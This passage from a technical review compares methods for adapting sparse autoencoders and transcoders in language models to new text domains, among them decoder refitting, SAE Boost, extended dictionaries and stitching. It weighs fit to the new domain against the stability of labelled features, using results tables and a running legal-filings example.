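| Fine-tuned | 0.802 / 0.0015 | 0.687 / 0.0068 | 1.155 / 0.0218 | 1.618 / 0.0216 | 1.832 / 0.0131 | 1.880 / 0.0174 |
| Retrained | 0.856 / 0.0375 | 0.797 / 0.0065 | 1.276 / 0.0300 | 1.681 / 0.0563 | 1.848 / 0.0261 | 1.855 / 0.0209 |
| SAEBoost | 0.786 / 0.0120 | 0.650 / 0.0098 | 1.243 / 0.0448 | 1.451 / 0.0211 | 1.598 / 0.0152 | 1.830 / 0.0166 |
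| GAE | 0.871 / 0.0011 | 0.809 / 0.0037 | 1.303 / 0.0017 | 1.677 / 0.0207 | 1.946 / 0.0098 | 1.885 / 0.0163 |

GAE had the lowest cross-entropy change in all six settings and the highest comprehensiveness in five. Two further methods, one trained on the model's own output and one that gave more weight to poorly reconstructed source examples, never outperformed GAE on either measure.

The two measures often moved in different directions. On Pythia, SAEBoost reduced the cross-entropy change on new web text and on filings, but the most important features had less effect on the output than before. Retraining did the opposite in those two settings. Fine-tuning improved both measures, or left them unchanged, for every SAE, but not for the GPT-2 transcoder:

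| Method | New web text | Filings | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.017 / 0.0281 | 1.025 / 0.0201 | 0.737 / 0.0473 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.984 / 0.0172 | 1.117 / 0.0047 | 0.579 / 0.0105 |
| Retrained | 1.118 / 0.0218 | 1.034 / 0.0015 | 0.528 / 0.2763 |
| SAEBoost | 1.476 / 0.0177 | 1.542 / 0.0072 | 0.921 / 0.0212 |
| GAE | 1.494 / 0.0167 | 1.618 / 0.0009 | 0.963 / 0.0014 |

On the adversarial prompts, fine-tuning cut the transcoder's cross-entropy change by more than three quarters, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.737 to 0.579, a decline that monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed.

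GAE also slightly improved a public 131,072-feature SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. On adversarial prompts, comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and the cross-entropy change fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The calculation took about 30 seconds, compared with nearly five and a half hours for fine-tuning on 200,000 activations.

GAE also beats the best rival only narrowly in many cases. For the GPT-2 SAE, its leads on comprehensiveness were about 2%. The main results come from one random seed and have no error bars. The researchers chose r, the penalty weights and α separately for each setting while monitoring comprehensiveness and cross-entropy on held-out target data. This favours GAE unless the rivals were tuned on the same measures.

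The cross-entropy results are also sensitive to those choices. With the GPT-2 transcoder on adversarial prompts, the change was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. The result with 4,096 is worse than fine-tuning's 0.0105. For the GPT-2 SAE, the lowest value reported when r was varied is 0.0049, at r = 640, but the main result for the same prompts is 0.0017, at r = 512. Both are far below the unadapted SAE's 0.0406, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

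### Is misalignment the cause?

Results from a small artificial network fit the explanation. As the researchers rotated and rescaled the inputs more, the unadapted SAE's gap and reconstruction error rose together. GAE kept the gap near zero and the error almost flat.

Real SAEs fit the explanation less well. This table gives the faithfulness gap of each unadapted dictionary at r = 64, where the maximum is 11.31:

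| Dictionary | Source text | New web text | Filings | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The bound on the gap assumes that the dictionary matches the active subspace of its source domain. The transcoders match it partly, but the SAEs barely match it, and their gaps were already large before any shift. For comparison, a random 64-dimensional subspace would have a gap of about 10.8 in GPT-2 and 11.1 in Pythia. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a dictionary's main directions depend on how many features point in each direction, regardless of how often those features fire.

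The unadapted dictionaries also didn't always do worse on new text. On unseen text from its own source domain, the Pythia SAE had a comprehensiveness of 1.438 and a cross-entropy change of 0.0246. It did better on both measures for new web text and filings, and about equally well on adversarial prompts. The Pythia transcoder's comprehensiveness was 0.746 on source text and between 0.828 and 1.091 on the three shifted sets. The GPT-2 transcoder's comprehensiveness fell only on adversarial prompts, from 1.011 to 0.737. Scores on different prompts aren't strictly comparable, but these give little sign of a general failure for GAE to repair.

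GAE helped even on source text, where there was no shift, raising the GPT-2 transcoder's comprehensiveness from 1.011 to 1.109 and the Pythia SAE's from 1.438 to 1.508. Lim, Kim and colleagues suggest that any sample of 2,000 prompts has its own geometry and that GAE adapts to it. The gains were usually larger on shifted text, so the shift probably matters, but some of the improvement seems to come from refitting the decoder to almost any recent sample.

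Closing the gap did not by itself improve explanations, and the fit could improve without it. In the rotation-only test described earlier, the GPT-2 transcoder's gap closed but its comprehensiveness fell. Lim, Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to a looser pairing between each feature's encoder row and its decoder direction. The refit then raised comprehensiveness from 0.44 to 0.96 but reopened a gap of 1.59. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the cross-entropy change, even though it left angles of 40 to 90 degrees between the transcoder's subspace and the active one.

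### What happens to a single feature

With the encoder frozen, the refit moves a feature's direction towards whatever it can help reconstruct in the target sample, much as ordinary retraining does. In the earlier example, feature 4,217 fired on dismissed claims 80% of the time in filings, and its new direction had a cosine of 0.24 with the old one. The preservation penalty reduces this movement. If the feature fires on one token in 200 at strength 4, its mean squared activation is 0.08. If it also fires independently of other features and the rotation did not change its direction, a λ_pres of 0.2 gives the preserved direction a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, and the cosine is about 0.96. With λ_pres at 0.04, the cosine is 0.66. The researchers used values from 0.04 to 2.

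The refit has no data on features that are silent in the sample, so it gives each one exactly its rotated direction, with everything outside the r dimensions removed. A feature that fires on one token in 5,000 has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from 2,048 activations. For the Pythia SAE on new web text and adversarial prompts, r was 4, so the directions of all silent features ended up in the same four-dimensional space. These features still fire on the right tokens, but their directions are no longer distinct enough to separate many concepts. The researchers list this loss of information as a limitation.

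Adaptation can change a feature's effect on the output even when the feature isn't rare. On one prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", three features had the same activations before and after adaptation, but their combined score for favouring nationality words over other words went from −0.55 to +1.39. This is an improvement for a team that wants its explanation to match the model's prediction, but a reversal for a team that relied on the old effects.

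That case overstates the typical change, partly because the researchers chose the three features for their effect after adaptation. In a fairer test, they used only the unadapted dictionary and source text to choose three features for each of three concepts (nationality, first names and professions). On unseen adversarial prompts, the direct effect kept its sign in 93–96% of cases, and the correlations between the old and new effects ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Lim, Kim and colleagues say this doesn't establish that meaning or causal effect is preserved in general, and nine features are too few to show it.

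Such a change may matter more for features in later layers. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that early-layer features in Llama 3.1 8B mostly recognise particular input tokens, while late-layer features mostly promote particular output tokens. Freezing the encoder would therefore preserve much of an early feature's role, but a late feature's role depends more on the direction that GAE changes.

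Liu and Deng also give a way to check for such changes without running any text through the model. Multiplying a decoder direction by the model's output matrix, after the model's final normalisation, scores each token by how strongly the feature promotes it. A team could compare each labelled feature's top ten tokens before and after adaptation. The scores predict real effects. When the researchers deleted features with a coherent set of top tokens, the score of the leading token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features. But many features have no coherent set of top tokens, and some mainly affect where the next layer attends, which this check would miss.

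Steering is especially sensitive to changes in a feature's direction. Arad and colleagues found that features steer much better when their top tokens match their effect on the model's output than when those tokens only match the text that activates them. A team that picked feature 4,217 for steering would have to retest it with its new direction or keep steering with the saved old one.

Changing only the decoder can't make an SAE detect anything new, because the feature activations stay the same. If a probe on those activations couldn't separate dismissals "with prejudice" from other dismissals before the change, it still can't afterward, however well the new decoder reconstructs the filings. To detect that distinction, the SAE needs a new feature with its own encoder row.

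## Can new features be added without changing the old ones?

The legal-technology team can detect dismissals "with prejudice" without changing feature 4,217 by putting the new feature in a second SAE. Koriagin and colleagues call this approach SAE Boost. They freeze the original SAE, train a smaller one on what the original fails to reconstruct in the target domain, and add the two outputs.

### How SAE Boost works

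1. Run the old SAE on target-domain text and record its reconstruction error, e = x − x̂_old.
2. Train a second SAE whose output ê approximates that error, by minimising ‖e − ê‖² with a separate limit on how many new features can fire.
3. Use x̂_old + ê as the reconstruction of any new activation.

Adding the outputs of two SAEs is equivalent to joining their dictionaries, as Gadgil, Lin and Lee prove in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025):

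x̂ = W_old z_old + W_new z_new + b_old + b_new

The old features keep their numbers, and the new ones take the numbers after them.

This training can't cause drift in the old features. Their decoder directions stay fixed, and their activations depend only on x and the old encoder, which is also fixed. The new features can't push an old one out of the top k either, because the second SAE selects its active features separately. Feature 4,217 therefore keeps its label, probe and steering direction, but any mistakes it makes on court filings also remain.

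### Fit to the new domains

Koriagin and colleagues tested SAE Boost on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each second SAE on one billion tokens from one domain, giving it 1,024 features, of which about five could fire per token. These are results for Qwen:

| Target text | EV, frozen SAE | EV, SAE Boost |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 |
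| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The average number of active features per token (L0) rose by only 5 for chemistry and for each of the seven languages. Explained variance (EV) on general web text stayed at 0.719 after training on UN debates, chemistry or Russian.

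SAE Boost achieved 52% of full fine-tuning's improvement in EV on UN debates, 55% on chemistry and 72% on Russian. Increasing the number of active new features per token from 5 to 50 closed only about a third of the remaining gap on UN debates. EV rose from 0.774 to 0.798, while L0 rose from 61 to 106. Full fine-tuning reached an EV of 0.850 with an L0 of 50. The rest of the gap may come from the small number of new features, or from old features that fit the domain poorly and can't adjust.

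The new features also seem to be interpretable. In detection scoring, labels for the 1,024 chemistry features scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random sample of old features. However, the researchers tested the new features on chemistry text and the old ones on educational web text. Chemistry's distinctive vocabulary may make labels easier to apply.

### Why web text can still suffer

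Although the old features can't drift, the combined reconstruction of web text can get worse, because the second SAE may fire there too. Its output changes the squared error by

‖e − ê‖² − ‖e‖² = ‖ê‖² − 2 e · ê

If ê is unrelated to the old SAE's error, the second term averages to zero and the error grows by the average of ‖ê‖². The second SAE trains only on the target domain, so its loss doesn't penalise this increase.

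Koriagin and colleagues found that adding a second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce general EV by up to 31%. If that is a relative drop, EV would fall from 0.719 to about 0.50, slightly below the 0.515 measured after full fine-tuning on UN debates. After about 200 million tokens of training, the change was under 1%. They attribute the early drop to poorly defined features. Elsewhere they give 50 million tokens as the minimum, so the threshold is approximate.

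SAE Boost usually scored below GAE in the later tests by Lim, Kim and colleagues. They trained the second SAEs on 100 million tokens, so some may have been undertrained.

The second SAE's offset, b_new, could also cause errors, because it is added to every reconstruction even when no new feature fires. In a small simulation in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one feature on data with two independent concepts. The concept without a feature appeared in 20% of inputs, and the offset learned that concept's direction at a strength of 0.2. Likewise, b_new could absorb the average error on court filings and then add it to reconstructions of web text.

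New features can fire on web text without doing harm. When the second SAE had 50 active features per token on UN debates, it had about 22 on web text, and general EV rose slightly, to 0.721. A team should therefore monitor EV on both domains during training. If the team knows which domain a document comes from, it can also omit ê for web text and recover the old reconstruction exactly.

### Extending the dictionary

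Instead of training a separate SAE, a team can add encoder rows and decoder directions to the old one. Koriagin and colleagues compared this "extended SAE" with SAE Boost and with stitching, which copies features from another SAE:

| Method | Chemistry EV | Chemistry L0 | General EV | Russian EV | Russian L0 | General EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE | 0.571 | 47 | 0.719 | 0.455 | 57 | 0.719 |
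| SAE Boost | 0.716 | 52 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 |
| Extended SAE | 0.726 | 56 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 |
| Stitching | 0.590 | 49 | 0.715 | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 |

The extended SAE fit both domains slightly better than SAE Boost, but it used more features per token, which may explain most of its advantage. On UN debates, SAE Boost's explained variance rose by 0.007 with 5 more active features and by 0.014 with 15 more. The extended SAE led by 0.010 with 4 more features on chemistry and by 0.016 with 9 more on Russian.

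Extending the autoencoder protects old features less reliably. Even with the old weights frozen, a new legal feature can displace feature 4,217 from the top k. If the old weights keep training, the old features' directions can change too.

Chanin and colleagues measured such changes without changing the domain. They added 64 features to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained all the weights on another 250 million tokens of the same kind of text. As a control, they trained a copy without the new features on the same tokens. For each old feature, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies. They then measured how much of that difference lay in the span of the new features' directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

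The result was above zero at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and much higher at 4,096 and below. Merely adding features can therefore change the old ones if the old ones continue to train.

### Stitching in features from another SAE

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced stitching, which compares SAEs of different sizes by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checking whether reconstruction improves. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved reconstruction, while near-duplicates usually made it worse because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

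Copying in a feature can increase the error if an old feature already captures part of the same component. Suppose an activation contains a component t of length one, and the old SAE has a feature whose direction has a cosine of c with t. At its best activation, the old feature leaves a squared error of 1 − c². If the team copies in a feature that supplies t in full, the old feature's contribution becomes excess, and the squared error is c². The copy therefore reduces the error only if c² is less than 1 − c², which means c must be below about 0.71.

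That is close to the cut-off of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues chose for GPT-2 after exploratory analysis. They used 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, so the calculation doesn't give a universal threshold. They added new features below the cut-off one by one, and used those above it to replace similar old features. A team that wants to keep its labels can't make these replacements freely, because they delete features its tools may use.

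Koriagin and colleagues instead stitched in the features that full fine-tuning had changed most. This gave only 6% of full fine-tuning's improvement on UN debates (an EV of 0.703), 7% on chemistry and 13% on Russian. Double counting may be one reason, since a feature can change a lot and still overlap with other features in the old SAE. SAE Boost avoids much of this problem on target text by training its new features alongside the old SAE's actual output.

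### Several domains at once

A company might want features for law, chemistry and Russian in the same SAE. Koriagin and colleagues tested this by applying the additions for UN debates, chemistry and Russian together:

| Method | Chemistry EV | Chemistry L0 | Russian EV | Russian L0 | General EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 0.711 | 54 | 0.714 | 66 | 0.712–0.713 |
| Extended SAE | 0.712 | 61 | 0.720 | 81 | 0.701–0.704 |
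| Stitching | 0.510 | 51 | 0.503 | 62 | 0.677–0.685 |

SAE Boost's EV was only 0.005 lower on chemistry and 0.011 lower on Russian than with a single second SAE. Stitching did worse on chemistry than the original frozen SAE, which had an EV of 0.571.

Some interference is to be expected, because each second SAE is trained to correct the original SAE without the other additions present. If the UN and chemistry SAEs both supply the same missing component g, their sum contains 2g, so the error in that direction is as large as if neither had supplied it.

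Training the second SAEs in sequence would avoid this, because each would learn only what the previous ones had missed. But the team could no longer remove one domain's SAE without affecting those trained after it.

### Earlier domain-specific SAEs

Researchers had tried residual training on domain text before SAE Boost. The 2024 textbook experiment described earlier comes from Jacob Drori's post *Domain-specific SAEs*. The post compared fine-tuning with training a small new SAE directly on the textbooks and with training a small SAE on the old SAE's errors.

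The fine-tuned and direct SAEs preserved the language model's predictions slightly better at a given L0, but the residual SAE found features that were rarer in web text and less like the old ones. Two raters scored 100 mathematics features from each of the residual and direct SAEs, without knowing which SAE a feature came from. They rated the residual features as more specific to mathematics on average, and found a similar advantage in biology.

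The textbook collections were far smaller than the 100 million tokens in Koriagin and colleagues' warning. The post measured reconstruction only on the textbooks, so it doesn't show whether the residual SAEs made reconstruction of web text worse.

Training a new SAE directly on the new domain also leaves the old one unchanged, but the new features have no connection to the old numbering and would have to be labeled from scratch. The medical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* explained about 15–20% more variance in medical text than Gemma Scope's SAEs.

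### Finding rare concepts

SAE Boost minimises average error, so a concept that appears in only a few filings has little influence on which 1,024 features it learns. SAE Boost might therefore learn no feature for dismissals "with prejudice".

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) addressed this problem in *Decoding Dark Matter* with what they called specialised SAEs. Drori used the same name for residual SAEs, but Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of an existing SAE, so their method doesn't protect old features from drift. It is still useful here for its way of finding training text and its different loss.

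In one study, researchers searched a large web collection for passages similar to about 9,200 tokens of physics papers, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. SAEs fine-tuned on passages chosen by similarity of meaning preserved the language model's predictions better than SAEs fine-tuned on passages chosen by shared keywords. They also did better on physics questions and answers written in a different format. A team with few court filings could use the same kind of search to enlarge its training set, though 13.9 million tokens would still be too few for SAE Boost.

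The alternative loss gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

L_tilted = (1/t) log(average of exp(t L_n))

where L_n is the ordinary loss on example n and t controls the emphasis. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the result approaches the average of 2 when t is near zero, is 2.43 when t is 1, and approaches 3 as t grows. At high values of t, more of the rare physics terms were among the tokens that some feature promoted most strongly.

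In another test, Muhamed and colleagues used SAE features to correct a classifier that had learned to predict professions from gender because its training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Deleting gender-related features from the general SAE raised accuracy on the group classified least accurately from 24.4% to 76.0%, and deleting them from SAEs fine-tuned without the tilted loss raised it to 88.5%. But after the researchers retrained the classifier, the two results were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%. They chose how many features to delete using labelled, balanced data, which a team may not have. They also didn't test whether feature labels from the general SAE still applied after fine-tuning.

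### Concepts split between old and new features

Adding features can leave one concept divided between the two SAEs. Suppose feature 4,217 fires at strength 2 on terminated leases in filings, but correct reconstruction requires strength 4. The second SAE can reduce the error by learning a feature with almost the same direction and firing it at strength 2. The reconstruction is then correct, but a probe that uses only feature 4,217 gets half the necessary strength. If the team steers with one feature, it also has to decide whether to change the other.

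Koriagin and colleagues checked for duplicates by comparing five chemistry features with their three closest matches in the old dictionary. The closest match for "chemistry energy values" was a feature for chemical reaction terms, and the closest match for "oxygen in chemical contexts" was a feature for numerical thresholds. The five features look new, but the researchers selected them, and five out of 1,024 is a small sample. A team could calculate each of the 1,024 features' largest cosine similarity with any old feature and inspect the highest values.

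New features also tend to be narrower than old ones. Gadgil and colleagues trained eight SAEs in sequence on the same general text, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. In Pythia-160M, one feature from the first SAE represented programming and technical terms in general, while one from the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes feature splitting, a similar effect in wider dictionaries where several selective features replace a broad one. SAE Boost instead keeps the broad feature and adds selective ones.

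Detecting a concept may therefore take more than one feature. When Gadgil and colleagues classified news articles by topic using Pythia-70M, their sequence of SAEs reached 75.9% accuracy with the best feature and 80.3% with the best two. For identifying the language of European Parliament documents, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.3%. When they averaged eight independently trained SAEs instead, a second feature raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points on news and not at all on languages.

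Sequential training still had advantages over a single wide SAE with the same number of features. On Gemma 2 2B, it explained 99.5% of the variance, compared with 94.8%. Features from different training runs also resembled each other more, with an average best-match cosine of 0.583 instead of 0.268. These experiments involved no change of domain.

### Mistakes that freezing preserves

Freezing prevents useful changes to old features as well as harmful ones. Chanin and colleagues describe feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes part of a missing concept into the feature for a related concept. In one simulation, a specific concept could appear only when a general concept did. The SAE had only one feature, which mainly represented the general concept but included the specific one at about a quarter of the strength.

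Suppose feature 4,217 has such a mixture. Let u be the direction for contract termination and v the direction for misconduct, perpendicular and each of length one. The feature's decoder direction is proportional to u + 0.25v, and its encoder row is the same as its decoder direction, with no offset. For a contract terminated because of misconduct, the activation is u + v, and the old SAE produces

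1.18u + 0.29v, leaving an error of −0.18u + 0.71v

A new feature trained on this error would have a cosine of 0.97 with the true misconduct direction, but it would also point slightly away from termination. If the contract ended for another reason, the old SAE would still add 0.24v, a false sign of some misconduct. Correcting that would take another new feature pointing the opposite way. If both SAEs could be trained together, feature 4,217 could lose its misconduct component and the new feature could represent v alone.

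On the other hand, a frozen encoder prevents new features from absorbing old ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers an SAE's loss when one concept appears only alongside another. However, SAE Boost can't make feature 4,217 stop firing on "termination for cause", because that would require changing the original encoder. If the feature already failed to fire on that phrase after the original training, adding a second SAE wouldn't fix it, and the team would also have to search with another feature to find the passages it missed.

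## How should stability be weighed against fit to the new domain?

Adaptation can range from freezing every old feature to retraining every weight. Between these extremes, a team can vary the penalty strength, the share of replayed source text, the training length or the number of added features. Each setting gives a different combination of fit to web text, fit to court filings and feature stability. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

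Continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones, involves a similar tradeoff. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied how much an image classifier's features could change during training. More change helped the classifier learn each new task but also made it forget more, and an intermediate amount gave the best final performance. The best amount was the same for narrow and wide networks, so researchers could find it using less compute on a narrow one. It isn't clear whether the best amount would also carry over from small SAEs to large ones.

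### The frontier for UN debates

In their test of replay and training length, Koriagin and colleagues plotted part of this frontier as each run's EV on general web text against its EV on UN debates. An ideal SAE would have high EV on both. SAE Boost came closer to this ideal than the fine-tuning runs did, and it needed no general text for training.

The closest point on the plot isn't the best choice for every team. Full fine-tuning fits the debates better than SAE Boost does, so a team that analyses only the debates might prefer it. The plot also has no axis for feature stability.

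In full fine-tuning, longer training gives the old features more time to move, but in SAE Boost they can't move, and short training damages the fit to web text. Koriagin and colleagues warn that stopping early based on target-domain scores alone may produce poor features. Letting more of the new features fire reduces sparsity rather than source fit.

### When full fine-tuning is worthwhile

One way to choose between two SAEs is to average their EV over the text that the team expects to analyse. Let p be the share of that text that comes from UN debates. Full fine-tuning gains 0.076 EV over SAE Boost on the debates (0.850 − 0.774) and loses 0.204 on general text (0.719 − 0.515). It has the higher average if

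0.076p > 0.204(1 − p), which means p > 0.204 / 0.280 ≈ 73%

The same calculation for the other two domains, and for a comparison with the frozen SAE, gives these break-even shares:

| Target domain | Full fine-tuning against SAE Boost | Full fine-tuning against the frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 73% | 57% |
| Chemistry | 69% | 50% |
| Russian | 66% | 35% |

Fine-tuning the SAE on Russian is better than leaving it unchanged if at least just over a third of a team's text is in Russian. If the team could also use SAE Boost, fine-tuning is worthwhile only when that share is at least about two thirds.

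These figures leave out sparsity. At the break-even share for UN debates, both methods average about 58 features per token. For chemistry, full fine-tuning uses about 64 and SAE Boost 51, so a team that values sparse codes would need a share above 69% to prefer fine-tuning. For Russian, fine-tuning is slightly sparser, at 55 against 58. Koriagin and colleagues don't report cross-entropy for the fine-tuned SAEs, so readers can't repeat the calculation with that measure.

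The calculation also assumes that one SAE has to handle all the text. A team that knows where each document comes from could instead use the original SAE on web text and the fine-tuned one on UN debates, with EVs of 0.719 and 0.850 whatever the value of p. But it would have to maintain two dictionaries, and the same feature number might mean different things in each.

EV doesn't measure labelling work or, most importantly, whether old labels are still valid. A team with 300 labelled features would have to recheck all of them after full fine-tuning but none after SAE Boost, although it might want to label some of the 1,024 new features.

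### The penalty also determines which features move

Two adapted SAEs can have similar EVs even though different features have changed. Suppose the encoder and all other features stay fixed, and training on filings alone would move a feature's decoder direction from d_old to d_new. With a penalty of λc‖d − d_old‖², the direction covers only part of that distance:

share of the distance moved = a / (a + λc)

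Here a is the feature's mean squared activation on filings, and c is its weight in the penalty. The table compares two penalties for three features whose activation is 4 whenever they fire. The first penalty (λ = 0.08) gives every feature the same weight, c = 1. The second (λ = 1) weights each feature by its mean squared activation on web text, as elastic weight consolidation does for the decoder.

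| Feature | Firing rate on web text | Firing rate on filings | Moved, equal weights | Moved, importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract termination (4,217) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 50% | 96% |
| Dates | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 67% | 50% |
| Recipes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1% |

If d_old and d_new are one unit apart for every feature, the two penalties leave almost the same extra squared error on filings, 0.039 and 0.042. On web text, importance weighting adds less error, 0.043 against 0.072, so its EV looks better. But it lets feature 4,217 move nearly all the way to its new direction, because that feature matters little to the average reconstruction of web text. Replaying web text for half of the training tokens would move these features by the same amounts.

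To protect the label, the team could multiply feature 4,217's weight in the equal-weight penalty by ten. The feature would then move only 9% of the way, and the extra error on filings would rise by 0.046.

Ning and colleagues set such weights automatically when they fine-tune a language model. They use each feature's mean absolute activation to estimate how much a task uses it, give neighbouring features part of that score, and let high-scoring features change most. A team retraining an SAE should instead set the weights according to which features its tools depend on.

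The main loss also matters. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs for physics with the ordinary loss, the fit improved, but explanations of the features predicted their activity no better than those for an SAE fine-tuned on general web text. The explanations predicted activity better with the tilted loss, which emphasises badly reconstructed examples. This loss also made the features fire more broadly, which helps find rare concepts but makes precise control harder.

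Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on samples chosen to be far apart. The spread-out samples produced features that were easier to describe in 79% of matched comparisons, but the random samples gave better reconstruction. These SAEs started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind of sample would affect drift.

### The case for a separate medical dictionary

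In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby argue for training a new SAE on a single domain without trying to preserve an old one. An SAE has a limited number of features, and they say broad training data fills most of them with common, generic patterns. Training only on medical text frees those features for medical concepts.

They trained SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The new SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every sparsity level, and they also preserved the model's predictions better. The researchers also tested whether a linear function of the activations could predict the reconstruction error. If it can, the SAE has probably missed directions that it could have represented. The medical SAEs' error was less predictable, which suggests that they missed fewer of these directions.

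The paper's examples of features from the medical SAEs include "infectious mononucleosis" and "hair cells in the auditory system", while its examples from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and forms of the verb "get". Both kinds of label predicted activations well. The label for "get" had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99. The medical features' advantage in these examples is therefore their clinical relevance, which F1 doesn't measure. The broader comparison of F1 scores also favoured the medical SAE, but that SAE had about 65,000 features, compared with about 32,000 in the Gemma Scope SAE. The discussion also mentions better steering, but the paper reports no steering experiment.

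The training data was also narrow. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and the interpretability tests used the same combined dataset as training. Muhamed and colleagues found that repeated training on a small set of physics papers improved the fit to similar papers but worsened it for physics questions and answers. A medical SAE could likewise fit exam questions better than clinical notes.

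Sparsity may limit this problem. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on one medical collection and tested document retrieval on it and five others. With dense codes, a larger dictionary improved retrieval only on the training collection. With sparser codes of up to 256 active features, the smallest dictionary did at least as well as the larger ones on all six. A domain-specific SAE may therefore not need to be large.

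The evidence in *Resurrecting the Salmon* supports training SAEs on domain text, but not necessarily from random weights, because the researchers compared their SAEs only with unadapted ones. Koriagin and colleagues obtained large gains by fine-tuning an existing SAE, and Gupte and colleagues conclude that an SAE that no longer fits its model may need adaptation rather than replacement.

A new dictionary also makes it harder to compare domains. With a shared SAE, the legal-technology team can count how often feature 4,217 fires in news, contracts and filings. If each domain has its own SAE, the counts might differ because the features have different thresholds or because they detect different things. The team could match features between dictionaries and copy the labels of close matches. O'Neill and colleagues matched their features to Gemma Scope's and found that most pairs with similar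 decoder directions also had similar encoder rows, but they don't report how many labels would still apply.

The labels might not last long either. O'Neill and colleagues hope to train on more than 2 billion medical tokens. That larger run could mean labelling many features again, because Ghosh and colleagues could match few features between SAEs trained on small and large amounts of data. A separate SAE makes most sense for a team that works in one domain and has few existing labels but plenty of text.

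### Choosing a method

Before training, the team should list the features that its labels, probes and steering tools depend on, and estimate how much of its work will involve filings. It should also hold out four kinds of text:

- Web text, to measure source fit and drift.
- Filings from cases that don't appear in the training set.
- Legal text in another format, such as questions and answers, to detect overfitting to the style of filings.
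- Passages from both domains with labels for the concepts that the team needs to detect.

The team should leave part of each set unused until it has chosen its final SAE. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compares tuning on the current task, on stored examples and on validation sets from earlier tasks. Many continual-learning methods assume the old data is no longer available, but an SAE team can usually get more web text.

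The team can then estimate how much it could gain. A rough estimate of what Gupte and colleagues call the "staleness penalty" of an old dictionary is the difference between the frozen SAE and a copy fine-tuned without restrictions, which was 0.157 EV for UN debates. If the difference is small and the frozen SAE detects the necessary concepts, the team can leave it alone. Otherwise, the choice depends on what is wrong:

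| Situation | Method to try |
|---|---|
| Old features work but fire more or less strongly | Frozen SAE with new probe cut-offs |
| The dictionary lacks some concepts | SAE Boost |
| Features fire correctly but reconstruction is poor | The decoder refit of Lim, Kim and colleagues |
| Old features fire on the wrong passages | Fine-tuning with an anchor penalty |
| One domain, few labels, plenty of text | New domain-specific SAE |

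### Setting the penalty strength

*A continual learning survey* (2019) describes a search for penalty strength that an SAE team could adapt. The search finds a good learning rate for the new task, trains with a strong penalty, and then repeatedly multiplies the penalty's strength by a factor below one until performance on the new task reaches a threshold. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar search that lowers two penalty strengths, one before the other, and also stops if performance levels off. Neither search uses old data, but an SAE team that has web text can add a limit on drift and check drift directly.

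The threshold should be above the target EV the team can get without drift. On UN debates, SAE Boost reached 0.774, so an anchored SAE with an EV of 0.76 would put old labels at risk and still fit worse. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if the extra 0.026 EV is worth the drift. If no penalty strength meets both the threshold and the drift limit, the team could freeze the labelled features and add new ones.

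Another option is to set a hard limit on how far each feature's direction can move. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examines SAEs whose decoder directions must stay within a distance δ of mixtures of representative data points. A larger δ allows better reconstruction. For adaptation, the distance could instead be measured from each feature's old direction. If the old and new directions both have length one and δ is 0.5, their cosine similarity can't fall below 0.875.

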